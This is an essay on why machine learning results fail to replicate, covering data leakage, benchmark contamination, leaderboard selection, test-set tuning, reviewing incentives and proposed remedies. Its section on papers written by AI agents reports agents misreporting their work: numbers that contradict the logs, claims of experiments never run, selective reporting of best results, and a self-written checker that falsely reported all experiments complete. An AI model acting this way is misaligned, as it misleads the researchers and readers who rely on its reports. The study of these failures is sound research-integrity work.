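Researchers can easily choose a model's inputs using all the data by mistake, because they may still train and test the model on separate patients. Suppose a study has 20 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 genetic markers that have nothing to do with the disease, each present or absent at random. By chance, the best marker will typically match the diagnosis in 18 of the 20 patients. If the researchers pick this marker and only then set aside ten patients as a test set, it will be right for about nine of them, but only half the time for new patients.

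Unlike the others, the last type in the table gives the model no extra information. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes scores higher than they would be in the population the study is about. Many researchers would call it a failure of external validity.

Kapoor and Narayanan studied how leakage affects civil war prediction. Political scientists had traditionally used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs, such as national income and poverty rates, into a probability. Several papers claimed that more complex machine learning models did much better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a search and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared all their code and data.

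Four of the 12 papers, all published in leading journals, had leakage, and they were the only ones that claimed complex models were better. One filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and two others reused a dataset with filled-in values in a way that caused leakage. The fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The score was the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher risk than a randomly chosen case of peace, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leakage had helped logistic regression too, but the more flexible complex models could exploit the leaked information better, so leakage changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

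Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One of them had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. Its model scored 0.85, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and was not significantly better than any of the models it was compared with. Fixing leakage alone would not have made that comparison informative.

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields, using reviews by other researchers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its latest update in May 2024. AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls this count a vast underestimate, because systematic reviews in many fields find leakage in most of the studies examined. For example, a review of machine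 learning in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

That review alone accounts for almost a quarter of the 648. The total therefore depends heavily on which fields someone has reviewed, and it doesn't give the share of all papers with leakage. Not all the affected conclusions are false, since a model may still work after the leakage is corrected. But peer review and wide readership don't reliably catch leakage. A cancer study published in *Nature* in 2020 had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage in 2023, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

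Competitions like Kaggle's prevent several types of leakage because an outside organiser withholds the test answers. A scientist working alone usually has the whole dataset from the start. Scientists who adopted the engineers' models but not this division of labour lost one of the engineering tradition's main safeguards.

### Test questions in the training data

Language models have weakened that safeguard for engineers too. Developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. This form of leakage is called contamination. Outsiders usually can't check for it directly, because they don't know what text the developers used.

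Contamination can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model can solve 40 per cent of the problems in a test and has also memorised the answers to a random 30 per cent of them. It gets all the memorised problems right and 40 per cent of the rest, for a score of 58 per cent. A better model that can solve 50 per cent and has memorised none scores eight points lower.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes how contamination probably misled a line of research. Several groups had used reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and reported large gains, even when the training used little or no outside information about which answers were correct. Most of these gains were for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on well-known tests such as MATH-500 and AIME. The same methods seldom helped other models, such as Meta's Llama.

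The study found evidence that Qwen2.5's training data had included material from these tests. It then used a program to generate new arithmetic problems of any length and difficulty, which could not have been in the training data. On these problems, training with accurate rewards steadily improved the model beyond its original ability, but training with random or incorrect rewards did not. The apparent success of random or incorrect rewards on the old tests may have come from improving the model's recall of its training data.

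Long calculations also differ from competition problems, so a random reward might encourage a style of answering that helps with one and not the other. Contamination is the more natural explanation because it also accounts for the difference between Qwen and Llama, but the arithmetic test alone cannot prove it.

Ordinary checks would not have exposed the problem. A second group that wrote its own code, used many seeds and tested Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 would probably have confirmed the gains, while a third group using Llama would have found none. Both results would have been accurate, and the groups might have spent months searching their code for a difference that explained the disagreement.

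Hardt suggests training all models on the same task-specific data before testing them, so that all are similarly prepared. Language-model benchmarks also often combine many tasks into one ranking, which he sees as a separate problem. Adding a weak model to such a ranking can change the order of the top models, so the stability of the ImageNet rankings may not carry over to these benchmarks, even if no model has seen the test questions.

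### Private entries on a public leaderboard

A leaderboard can avoid fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type in any question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. Because the questions keep changing, a model cannot simply memorise the test.

Developers can still choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

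This is the same bias as in reporting the best of 20 variants. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of five points, the top rating would be about ten points too high on average. A small laboratory that enters a single model gets no such boost.

The site's operators rejected the criticism, saying that any developer could submit more models, so a company that tested fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also saw no point in publishing ratings for unreleased models, because the public could not try them. If every developer really had the same access, this answers the charge of favouritism, but it doesn't remove the statistical bias, since permission to enter 27 versions helps only those who can afford to build them. Counting only the votes cast after a company has chosen its version would remove that bias, because those votes played no part in the choice.

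### Equal and unequal advantages

Fregonara and colleagues tested whether it matters who gets the advantage of choosing settings on the test set. They trained eight network designs on each of five small benchmarks. For each design on each benchmark, they split the data at random 30 times and trained networks with 30 random settings per split, making 36,000 networks in all. They compared choosing the best setting on validation data, as textbooks advise, with choosing it on the test set.

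Tuning on the test set always raised the average score, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language test about whether one sentence follows from another. For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The CIFAR-10 gain also disappeared on the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, where the networks tuned on the test set did no better than the others.

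Two of the language models on RTE show what this does to a comparison.

| Accuracy on RTE (per cent) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tuned on the test set | 73.62 | 73.08 |
| Only DeBERTa tuned on the test set | 73.62 | 74.65 |
| Both tuned on the test set | 74.88 | 74.65 |

RoBERTa beat DeBERTa when both models or neither were tuned on the test set, but lost when only DeBERTa was. The other results were similar. When all eight designs were tuned on the test set, the winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and only two pairs of adjacent designs swapped ranks. When only one design was tuned on it, that design overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark. However, Fregonara and colleagues tried settings at random, and a person or program that learned from each score might overfit more.

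Equal treatment in this sense also requires that the methods benefit equally. The civil-war researchers gave the same leaked data to logistic regression and to the complex models, but the complex models benefited more. Even when every method's score is inflated by the same amount, the inflation is harmless only if the ranking is all that matters. A hospital that wants to know how many diagnoses a program will get wrong needs an accurate score.

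The damage also depends on how much a model or its designers can learn about the answers. A score on 10,000 photographs can take 10,001 values, so it conveys at most about 13 bits. The correct labels for 10,000 photographs in ten categories contain about 33,000 bits. Researchers would need at least 2,500 scores to learn them all, and far more in practice, because most new scores are close to what they expected. A model whose training data includes the test answers can learn all 33,000 bits directly from that data.

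## How one paper combines the three standards and escapes all three

A paper can contain a correct theorem, a higher benchmark score and a significant test result while its main claim is false. In the invented paper on classifying photographs, for example, the authors claim that their new way of training a network beats the usual way by 1.2 points, and at every stage they do something that one of the three traditions considers good practice.

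### From an idea to a finished paper

Suppose the authors want to show the network easy photographs first and hard ones later. They try 20 variants, with different definitions of "easy", different learning rates and sometimes an extra layer. They train each variant only on the training photographs and score it on 10,000 test photographs, so they appear to respect the engineers' main safeguard, the held-out test set. But they keep the variant with the highest test score, so that score is no longer a fair estimate of how well the variant would do on new photographs.

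The chosen variant gets 7,940 photographs right and the baseline gets 7,820, so the new method wins by the engineering standard. But this compares the best of 20 attempts with a single run of the usual method on its default settings, and luck alone could account for most of the gap. The chosen variant also has the extra layer, so even a genuine gain might have nothing to do with the order of the photographs. Someone who just wants a good network could reasonably use this one, but the paper recommends the method, and the comparison doesn't show that the method is better.

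Next, the authors add a theorem. Because networks with many layers are hard to analyse, the theorem covers a one-layer version, whose error has a single lowest point. They prove that training from easy to hard reaches this point if the learning rate shrinks at a certain pace. The proof is correct, as the formal-science tradition requires. But training in random order would reach the same point, and the network that scored 79.4 per cent has many layers. The theorem would still be true if the gain in the experiment were zero, so it is not evidence for the gain.

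Finally, they run a significance test on the results table. Only one of the two networks is right on 1,000 of the test photographs, the new one on 560 and the baseline on 440. McNemar's test, a standard method for such paired results, divides the difference between these two counts by the square root of their total. This gives 120/√1000, or 3.8, and a p-value of about 0.00015.

The calculation treats the choice of test photographs as the only source of chance. Its result looks like overwhelming evidence by the standards of applied statistics, but at best it shows that one particular trained network is better than another on photographs like these, and a lucky seed may explain its lead. The calculation also assumes that the authors picked the two networks without looking at their results on these photographs.

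The theorem is therefore about a one-layer model, while the score and the p-value are about two trained networks. None of the three checks is about the method in general, but the authors can hide this by writing that their method "generalises better". Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, point out that "generalization" can mean going from training examples to test examples, from one population to another, or from an experiment to the real world. The invented paper has evidence only for the first meaning, but many readers will assume the third.

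### Exploratory work presented as a test

Exploratory research is open-ended work that looks for patterns and forms hypotheses. In confirmatory research, researchers fix a hypothesis and a design before testing. Trying 20 variants is exploratory, but the table and its p-value make the work look confirmatory, as if the authors had set out to test only the winning variant.

Herrmann and colleagues think most experimental papers in machine learning are like this. Researchers usually run experiments when introducing a new method, and present them as confirming that it is an improvement. Herrmann and colleagues think that trying out variants beforehand "largely invalidates" any significance test that follows.

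The invented paper shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the new method is no better than the old one, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the earlier examples. With 1,000 photographs on which the networks differ, a lead of 62 photographs, or 0.62 points, is significant at the 5 per cent level. The probability that the best of k variants achieves such a lead is

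1 − ∫ φ(b) Φ(b + 1.24)^k db,

where b is the baseline's luck in standard deviations and 1.24 is 0.62/0.5. If the test's assumptions held, a worthless method would win significantly 2.5 per cent of the time. With a single variant, luck in training raises this to 19 per cent, and with 20 variants it rises to 71 per cent. A reader who sees only the final table cannot tell which of these percentages applies.

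Herrmann and colleagues distinguish exploratory work that develops methods from exploratory work that seeks insight, for example by finding out when a method gives misleading results. They accept both kinds and want more of the second, but they object when authors forget, or leave out, how they arrived at their final comparison. After months of work, authors may sincerely remember the winning variant as the one they had believed in all along.

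Herrmann and colleagues accept the objection that research does not divide neatly into the two kinds. They call the division an oversimplification and place real studies on a continuum between two ideals, citing Szollosi and Donkin (2021) and Rubin and Donkin (2022), among others. A team may fix its datasets before it starts but choose its metric later, or form a new hypothesis halfway through and test it on fresh data.

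When a hypothesis was written down can be a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Suppose one team gets its idea from a chart of last week's results and tests it on photographs that nobody has used. Another team writes its hypothesis down a year in advance, then tunes its method on the test set. The first study gives better evidence, even though the second looks more confirmatory, because the first team's test results could not influence its choice of what to test.

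Because nobody has defined the population of datasets, Herrmann and colleagues concede that even the careful comparisons they recommend would be only "rough" confirmatory research. They cite psychologists who doubt that psychology is mature enough for the strict kind. If nobody can achieve strict confirmation, it is unfair to criticise a paper merely for lacking it. The stronger complaint about the invented paper is that its authors tried 20 variants and reported one.

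Placing research on a continuum can also make this complaint more precise. Herrmann and colleagues describe a proposal by Heinze and other biostatisticians to develop statistical methods in four phases, like those of drug development. Researchers first justify an idea by reasoning or proof, then test it in a narrow setting, then in a wide range of settings, and finally learn when the method is preferable to its rivals. The invented paper contains a first-phase theorem and a weak second-phase experiment, but its conclusion belongs to the fourth phase.

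### What reviewers ask for

The authors have good reasons to write the paper this way. Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, argue that the main conferences give little recognition to experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application. Reviewers often ask for better performance, and they ask for "theoretical justification" when a paper is purely experimental. Pure theory is an exception, because conferences have a subject area for it and reviewers judge it as theory.

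Suppose the second group, which found no gain, tunes the baseline properly and discovers where the 1.2 points came from. Its paper may be harder to publish than the mistaken one because it offers neither a theorem nor a better score. Nakkiran and Belkin found that the latest NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences had no subject area for such work and did not mention it in their calls for papers. These facts are easy to check, but the claims about what reviewers ask for rest on common knowledge in the field, which Nakkiran and Belkin call "folklore", and not on a count of reviews.

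Lipton and Steinhardt give examples from their own careers. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague did not approve of this but thought it was how reviewing worked. Steinhardt admits that he and a co-author once included theory that had limited relevance to their algorithm but might have made the paper seem deeper. They also criticise the convergence theorem in the original Adam paper because it covered only bowl-shaped problems, while the paper was mainly about training networks whose error has a more complicated shape. The theorem's proof also contained a separate error.

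They see a similar problem with experiments. Many researchers combine several changes without running an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to see which produces the gain. The long list of changes makes it look as if they did more work, but they skipped the experiment that would have been most useful to readers. In the invented case, just removing the extra layer might have shown that the order of the photographs made no difference.

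Lipton and Steinhardt chose examples from their own work and that of well-established researchers, so the examples show that successful researchers do these things, but not how often. Herrmann and colleagues quote Sculley and colleagues, who complained, also in 2018, that experiments had become "challenges to be 'won'" instead of a way to gain insight. Sculley and colleagues thought that experiments were getting larger and more complex faster than they were getting more rigorous.

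In *Design Principles for Falsifiable, Replicable and Reproducible Empirical ML Research*, Vranješ and Niggemann (2024) examined about 100 papers from the 2023 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They noted which of 11 practices the experimental papers mentioned, such as tuning, ablation, repeated runs and significance tests. No paper used all 11, but this is a demanding standard because some studies don't need every practice. They do not report how common each practice was. They call their selection random, but it consists of two runs of consecutively numbered papers.

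The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is also indirect, since it concerns which papers were accepted and not what the reviewers said. Reviewers at ICLR 2025 gave the min-p paper one of the conference's highest scores despite its unequal tuning. More than a third of the papers that ICML 2026 chose for oral presentation had no public code. Kasirzadeh (2025) reports in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* that fully AI-generated papers have passed review at ICLR and at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. None of this suggests that reviewers have become much stricter about experimental design, although a few striking cases cannot show what the average reviewer does.

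### Alchemy and steam engines

Researchers argued publicly about these standards in 2017, at the conference now called NeurIPS. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had won an award for the lasting influence of their earlier paper, *Random Features for Large-scale Kernel Machines*. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. He meant that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that they didn't understand well.

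Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He thought this was natural because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complex ones only when they become important in practice.

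LeCun also considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous. He recalled that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. They turned to methods with better guarantees, or even to "1957-style random feature methods", which was presumably a dig at the prize-winning paper. He compared these researchers to someone who looks for car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

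In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they had used "alchemy" to name a way of working that produces practical results, not as an insult. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi added that he did not think the problem was a lack of theory, and that "math for math's sake won't help". He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let researchers explain their insights to each other. He thought newcomers were confused because experts had learned what works by running huge numbers of experiments and could not easily pass this knowledge on.

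LeCun was right that a missing proof is a bad reason to reject a method. Adam, for example, became the most popular optimiser even though its original proof was wrong. LeCun's historical examples are less helpful for judging the invented paper. A steam engine that pumps water out of a mine plainly works, but to show that it is better than another engine, someone has to run both on the same coal and maintain them equally well. A reported gain of 1.2 points is likewise a claim that one method is better than another.

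Rahimi was right that poor understanding has practical consequences. Researchers credited PPO's success to clipping when other details of the program mattered more, so they could easily have copied the wrong part. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) draws a parallel with cryptography, which it says was also like alchemy before the work of Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. That history partly supports both men, because people used secret codes for centuries before there was a good theory of them, and the theory then let them reason about which codes were secure.

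Both men assumed that the tricks worked and disagreed about how much it mattered that nobody knew why. But the re-evaluations of language models, recommender systems and optimisers suggest that many improvements were much smaller than reported, or absent. The simple experiments Rahimi asked for would help with this problem too, because changing one thing at a time can reveal that a trick does nothing.

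### The same errors in psychology

Psychologists write few theorems and do not usually compete on benchmarks, but they also struggle to replicate published findings. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) drew on hundreds of papers to compare criticisms of experimental social psychology with criticisms of machine learning, and found many parallels. If researchers in both fields make the same mistakes, ordinary pressure to publish may explain more of machine learning's replication problems than its mixture of three traditions does.

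| | Social psychology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Result that gets published | a p-value below 0.05 | a score above the previous best |
| Flexible choices | transforming data after seeing the significance test | transforming data after seeing the scores |
| Unreported work | other analyses of the same data | other models trained before the winner |
| Narrow evidence | volunteers from a few rich countries | datasets from no defined population |
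| Procedure that inspires too much trust | random assignment and a significance test | separate training and test data |

Incentives could explain the first three rows. In both fields, a researcher needs a certain kind of result, has many ways of getting it and does not have to report the failures. Hullman and colleagues say that norms about what is publishable encourage researchers to "hack" their results. Psychologists hacked their results despite their training in statistics.

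Incentives are less useful for explaining which mistakes people overlook. No career advantage explains why so few people in the survey by Pham and colleagues knew that an experiment's implementation could change its result. The inventors of SFMEB published a software error that made their own method look worse. Mistakes like these are easier to explain by what researchers have learned to check. Pressure to publish may explain why researchers decorate a weak result, but the machine learning tradition of proving theorems explains why they often use a theorem to do it.

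The fields also differ in how easily a researcher can repeat an experiment. Herrmann and colleagues note that machine learning researchers have more control over their experiments, larger samples and lower costs, because they experiment on programs rather than people. This should make false findings easier to catch, but it also makes them easier to produce, since a team can try 20 variants over a weekend, while a psychologist would need 20 groups of volunteers.

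Hullman and colleagues think the deeper similarity is that claims in both fields are hard to refute. A psychologist may predict that one group will score higher than another without saying by how much. To refute this, a critic must show that the difference is exactly zero, which no finite sample can do. In machine learning, they see "a confusion between engineering artifacts and scientific knowledge". Researchers report that a model reached a certain accuracy on a benchmark. Since nobody has specified where such datasets come from, no new dataset can show that the researchers were wrong.

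This gives the researchers in the invented example a defence even after a failed replication. They can answer that their network got 7,940 photographs right, and anyone who downloads it can confirm this. The second group has refuted the claim about the method, but the original researchers can still defend the claim about the network. This defence comes mostly from engineering, and psychologists have no close equivalent because they rarely end an experiment with a working product.

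The models stayed in nearly the same order on the new ImageNet photographs, so claims about which model was better mostly held. Hullman and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the original claims no longer held in the rare cases where researchers collected new samples. Their comparison also can't show how much each cause contributes, because they collected criticisms and did not measure how often the errors occur or whether researchers under less pressure make fewer of them.

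### Papers written by AI agents

AI agents that write papers provide a rough check on the role of careers, because a program does not need publications to get a job. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), by a team from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, is the largest test of such papers among recent studies of research integrity. The team asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers. Most of the topics were in physics, chemistry and materials science, and three were in machine learning for science.

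Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a description of the research direction. It was also told the standards an AI judge would apply, for example that every number in the agent's paper must match an entry in the experiment's logs. Agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted any agent that stopped early, up to five times. The judge then checked each agent's paper, code and logs against a list of integrity requirements and the scientists' own criteria for success.

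Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, and none met all of the scientists' criteria. In 90 papers, the text did not match the code or procedure. In 85, the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68, the text claimed work that the agent had not completed. In 23, the agent had used held-out data during development. Only two papers presented hard-coded numbers as calculated results.

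Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions in two settings, but its program scheduled them in only one. The model then wrote a checker that took the list of required experiments from the same program. The checker reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four planned experiments had never run.

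The failure rate depends partly on how strict the grading is. A paper failed if it broke a single requirement. If meeting 90 per cent of the requirements had been enough to pass, 104 papers would have failed instead of 114. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents and got the best result, passing on 11 of its 15 papers. It may have favoured work that resembled its own.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a model from another company. This model ranked the groups of agents from different companies in the same order but passed twice as many papers. If it also passed twice as many of all 135 papers, about 93 would still fail. The general finding therefore seems sound, but the exact number is unreliable.

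They also examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four-fifths of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. For example, an agent might report the accuracy from one seed as the accuracy from another. A simple program that checks only whether each number appears somewhere in the files accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of these errors. The word "fabrication" therefore fits only a minority of the unsupported numbers, although both kinds mislead readers who rely on them.

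The records were often too poor to show how the agents had reached their results. Of the 135 papers, 128 lacked adequate versions of required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation, training logs for each seed or a list of what the agent had tried. Readers need these records to tell exploratory results from confirmatory ones.

The agents have no careers, so their failures suggest that a paper can claim more than its experiments support even without pressure to publish. But the agents may have learned similar habits from human papers, or from training that rewarded them for finishing tasks, so they are not free of every incentive. Many of their errors also look like carelessness, which neither explanation needs to account for.

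Other studies found errors closer to those in the invented paper. Kasirzadeh tested two open-source systems that write papers, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, and found that they chose easy benchmarks, leaked test data into training, misused metrics and selected results after seeing them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents' working notes show that they were aware of this, but their reports mentioned it only in passing or not at all. Once Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

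## What each remedy repairs and what it leaves open

The invented paper could leave out 19 of its 20 variants because reviewers saw only the finished text. Engineers usually respond to this kind of problem by asking researchers to share more of their work, and the large conferences tried that remedy first.

### Code, checklists and automated reruns

In 2019 NeurIPS began to expect, but not require, code for accepted papers that presented a new algorithm. It also made every author complete a checklist and invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) reports that 74.4 per cent of accepted papers had code by the final deadline, up from less than half the year before.

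The policy applied to everyone, so there is no comparison group to show whether some of this increase would have happened anyway. Reviewers made limited use of the code, reporting that authors supplied it in 5,298 cases, that they looked at it in 2,255 and that it helped them in 1,315. Papers with code received higher scores, but careful researchers may be more likely both to share code and to write good papers.

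The checklist includes questions about how authors split their data and which hyperparameters they tried. Honest answers could have revealed that the invented paper reported a variant chosen from 20 on the test set. But the answers were not always accurate. Authors said that about 40 per cent of submissions came with code, and reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5 per cent of those submissions. For 36 per cent of submissions, authors answered that error bars did not apply, although only 9 per cent of submissions had theory as their main subject. About a third of reviewers found the checklist useful. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme made the papers better.

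Raff and Farris (2022) argue in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* that released code can do harm. Their main example is word2vec, a 2013 method that represents each word as a list of numbers. Researchers studied it with the original program or direct translations of it, so they did not have to rebuild the method from the paper. Six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the program's steps differ from those described in the paper. Raff and Farris think that without the program, other groups would have failed to rebuild the method, and its inventors would have had to correct their description.

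They admit they don't know how to test this argument. The word2vec case also counts against it, because nobody could have found the mismatch without the code. A better way to get the benefit they want is to rebuild a method from the text first and open the released code afterwards. This used to take too much labour, but coding agents can now do some of it. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* tested agents on four papers, three times each. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agents matched all 158 results they had chosen as targets.

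Checking papers for errors has become cheaper too. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the lowest price of detecting half the errors in policy studies fell about 90-fold in a year. But the checkers miss more when a paper has several errors, and their confidence scores are too unreliable to use for deciding when a human can skip the check.

Conferences could run such checks before or after they accept a paper. Authors have the strongest reason to repair their code while they await a decision, and their help seems to matter. Pineau and colleagues note that in Raff's 2019 study, 85 per cent of attempts to reproduce a paper succeeded when the authors helped and 4 per cent when they did not reply, though authors who trusted their results may also have been more willing to reply. Checks after publication do not delay reviewing, but authors can ignore them.

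In either case, a rerun would not expose the unfair comparison in the invented paper. To expose it, an agent would have to tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method, which would take far more compute than a rerun.

### Competitions in which rivals tune their own methods

A competition can solve the tuning problem because the people who tune each method want it to win. AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, works this way. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round. The organisers fixed the networks, data and computers, and measured how long each algorithm took to reach a target score on eight tasks.

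In one division, entrants had to specify a single range of hyperparameters for all tasks. The organisers tried five settings from that range and counted the fastest. They did this five times with different seeds and took the median. In the other division, time an algorithm spent on tuning counted as training time. The organisers also tested the algorithms on altered versions of the tasks, for example with a different kind of layer. An algorithm that failed on the altered version lost its score for the original task.

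Ten teams submitted 18 entries. Distributed Shampoo won the first division, training networks about 28 per cent faster on average than a well-tuned variant of Adam. In the other division, only one entry beat the baseline, by about 8 per cent. ICLR had rejected Distributed Shampoo in 2021, according to a tweet that Schaeffer and colleagues cite, so the contest may have revealed a good method that reviewers had missed.

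The 28 per cent figure is less certain than the ranking because neither Distributed Shampoo nor the baseline reliably reached the target on every task, and the calculation treats each failure as a success just after the time limit. Distributed Shampoo won overall but was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks, so someone with a single task might do better with another entry.

Keller Jordan, who runs a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, relies on competition even more. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed error faster than the current record. In a post on optimisers, varunneal quotes Jordan as writing "I only trust speedruns" and as seeing no relationship between publishing good-looking results about an optimiser and whether it works.

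The main argument for speedruns is that they reward people for improving the baseline, whereas researchers writing a paper gain nothing by doing so. In a speedrun, the baseline is the current record, and anyone who beats it just by tuning it better takes the record. A new optimiser therefore has to beat settings that many rivals have already tried to improve.

The optimiser Muon came out of this contest, and the developers of two large Chinese language models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, later adopted it. They would have wasted a lot of computing time if it had not worked, so their choice is fairly good evidence for Muon. The contest's record time fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2, but entrants could change almost any part of the program, so the drop is weak evidence about any one optimiser. A newer version of the contest holds everything constant except the optimiser and related settings. Prime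 Intellect explains that entries must also pass a statistical threshold, which prevents people from winning with a lucky seed.

Even a fair speedrun shows only which optimiser is best for one dataset and one small model, with 124 million weights. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the fastest optimisers, including Muon, lost most of their lead over AdamW in models about ten times that size. The newer contest also counts training steps rather than time, which favours optimisers that do more work in each step.

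Wen and colleagues had no contestants to tune their methods, but their results agreed with AlgoPerf's on one general point. In both studies, the best algorithms multiplied the slopes by matrices instead of rescaling each slope separately, as Adam does. Because the two studies organised their tuning so differently, the same tuning mistake is unlikely to explain both results.

### Neutral comparisons and designs fixed in advance

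Statisticians prefer neutral comparison studies, in which researchers compare existing methods that they have no stake in and know roughly equally well. They therefore have no motive to tune one method harder or leave out an inconvenient rival. Anne-Laure Boulesteix and two colleagues proposed such studies in 2013, and Herrmann and colleagues, including Boulesteix, take up the proposal in their 2024 paper.

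Neutrality does not remove the freedom to choose a design. The comparison of 13 ways of predicting cancer survival was neutral, yet eight of the methods could come first, depending on which defensible design was used. Herrmann and colleagues therefore also want neutral researchers to fix the datasets, tasks and analysis in advance and keep to them. The best evidence that this helps is still a single case, NEMO, whose inventors reused an earlier design, and NEMO may simply have been a good method.

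Neutral researchers can also be equally unfamiliar with every method, which disadvantages the one that is hardest to use. They can only compare methods that already exist, so many people have chosen one before the results come out.

Preregistration means publishing the design before seeing the results. According to Vranješ and Niggemann, the researchers must name what they will vary, hold constant and measure, and state a hypothesis that the results could contradict. In the invented paper, the researchers would vary the order of the photographs, hold the network and the amount of tuning constant, and measure accuracy on new photographs. They might predict a gain of at least 0.5 points and calculate beforehand that they need 16 seeds per method to detect it.

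Preregistration would have ruled out choosing the best of 20 variants after the fact, but it is easier to get around in machine learning than in medicine. Doctors who register a trial can't know how their future patients will respond, whereas the photographs and labels in the benchmark are already public. A team could run the experiment first and register the design afterward. The plan is only convincing if the test data are new or if someone else keeps the labels hidden, as on Kaggle.

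Researchers could still explore freely if they presented the results as exploratory. This is the main attraction of the four phases that Heinze and other biostatisticians adapted from drug trials. Research on optimisers has examples of each phase.

| Phase | What researchers try to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The idea makes sense, by argument or proof | A proof that AMSGrad converges where Adam fails |
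| II | The method works in a narrow setting | Muon sets records with one small language model |
| III | It works in a wider range of settings | Wen and colleagues compare 11 optimisers on four sizes of model |
| IV | When to prefer it and when not to | Finding out how the choice between Mars and Muon depends on the amount of text in each step |

Phase III takes much more work than phase II. According to their slides, Wen and colleagues first searched every setting of every optimiser. They then tried more models and amounts of text, but searched again only for the settings that depended on scale. Finally, they used the trends to predict good settings for the largest model. Phase IV has barely begun, since even the comparison between Mars and Muon is based on two studies that disagreed.

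Nobody has tested whether labelling papers by phase makes their conclusions more reliable. In medicine, regulators can keep a drug off the market until it has passed the later phases, but engineers can adopt an optimiser the day after phase I. It would be hard to justify stopping them, because a bad optimiser usually wastes only computing time. By the time a method reaches phase IV, engineers may have moved on to another. The phases would therefore work mostly by limiting what authors claim. A phase II paper on the invented method could truthfully report a promising result on one benchmark if it also mentioned the 20 variants.

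### Known answers and stated meanings

A fair comparison is of little use if nobody knows what the score means, so Herrmann and colleagues recommend using simulated data alongside real data. Researchers who write the program that generates the data know the right answer for every case, and they know the population exactly because it is everything the program can produce.

For example, the invented paper relied on a guess about which photographs were "easy". The researchers could instead have generated pictures of simple shapes and blurred each one by a known amount, so that difficulty had a definite meaning. If starting with the sharp pictures did not help even in this setting, that would count against the paper's explanation. If it did help, they could vary the blur to find out when the order matters.

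The weakness of simulation is that its results depend on the researchers' assumptions. In several well-known papers, including one in *Nature* in 2024, researchers warned that language models would degrade drastically as the internet filled with text written by earlier models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that these researchers trained each new model only on the previous model's output, which assumes that developers would discard all other text. When other researchers trained on a more realistic mixture of real and generated text, the models got little or no worse. Some of the critics also wrote those later studies, so they are not neutral. The original experiments may have been correct, but they support the prediction only if developers would train models the same way.

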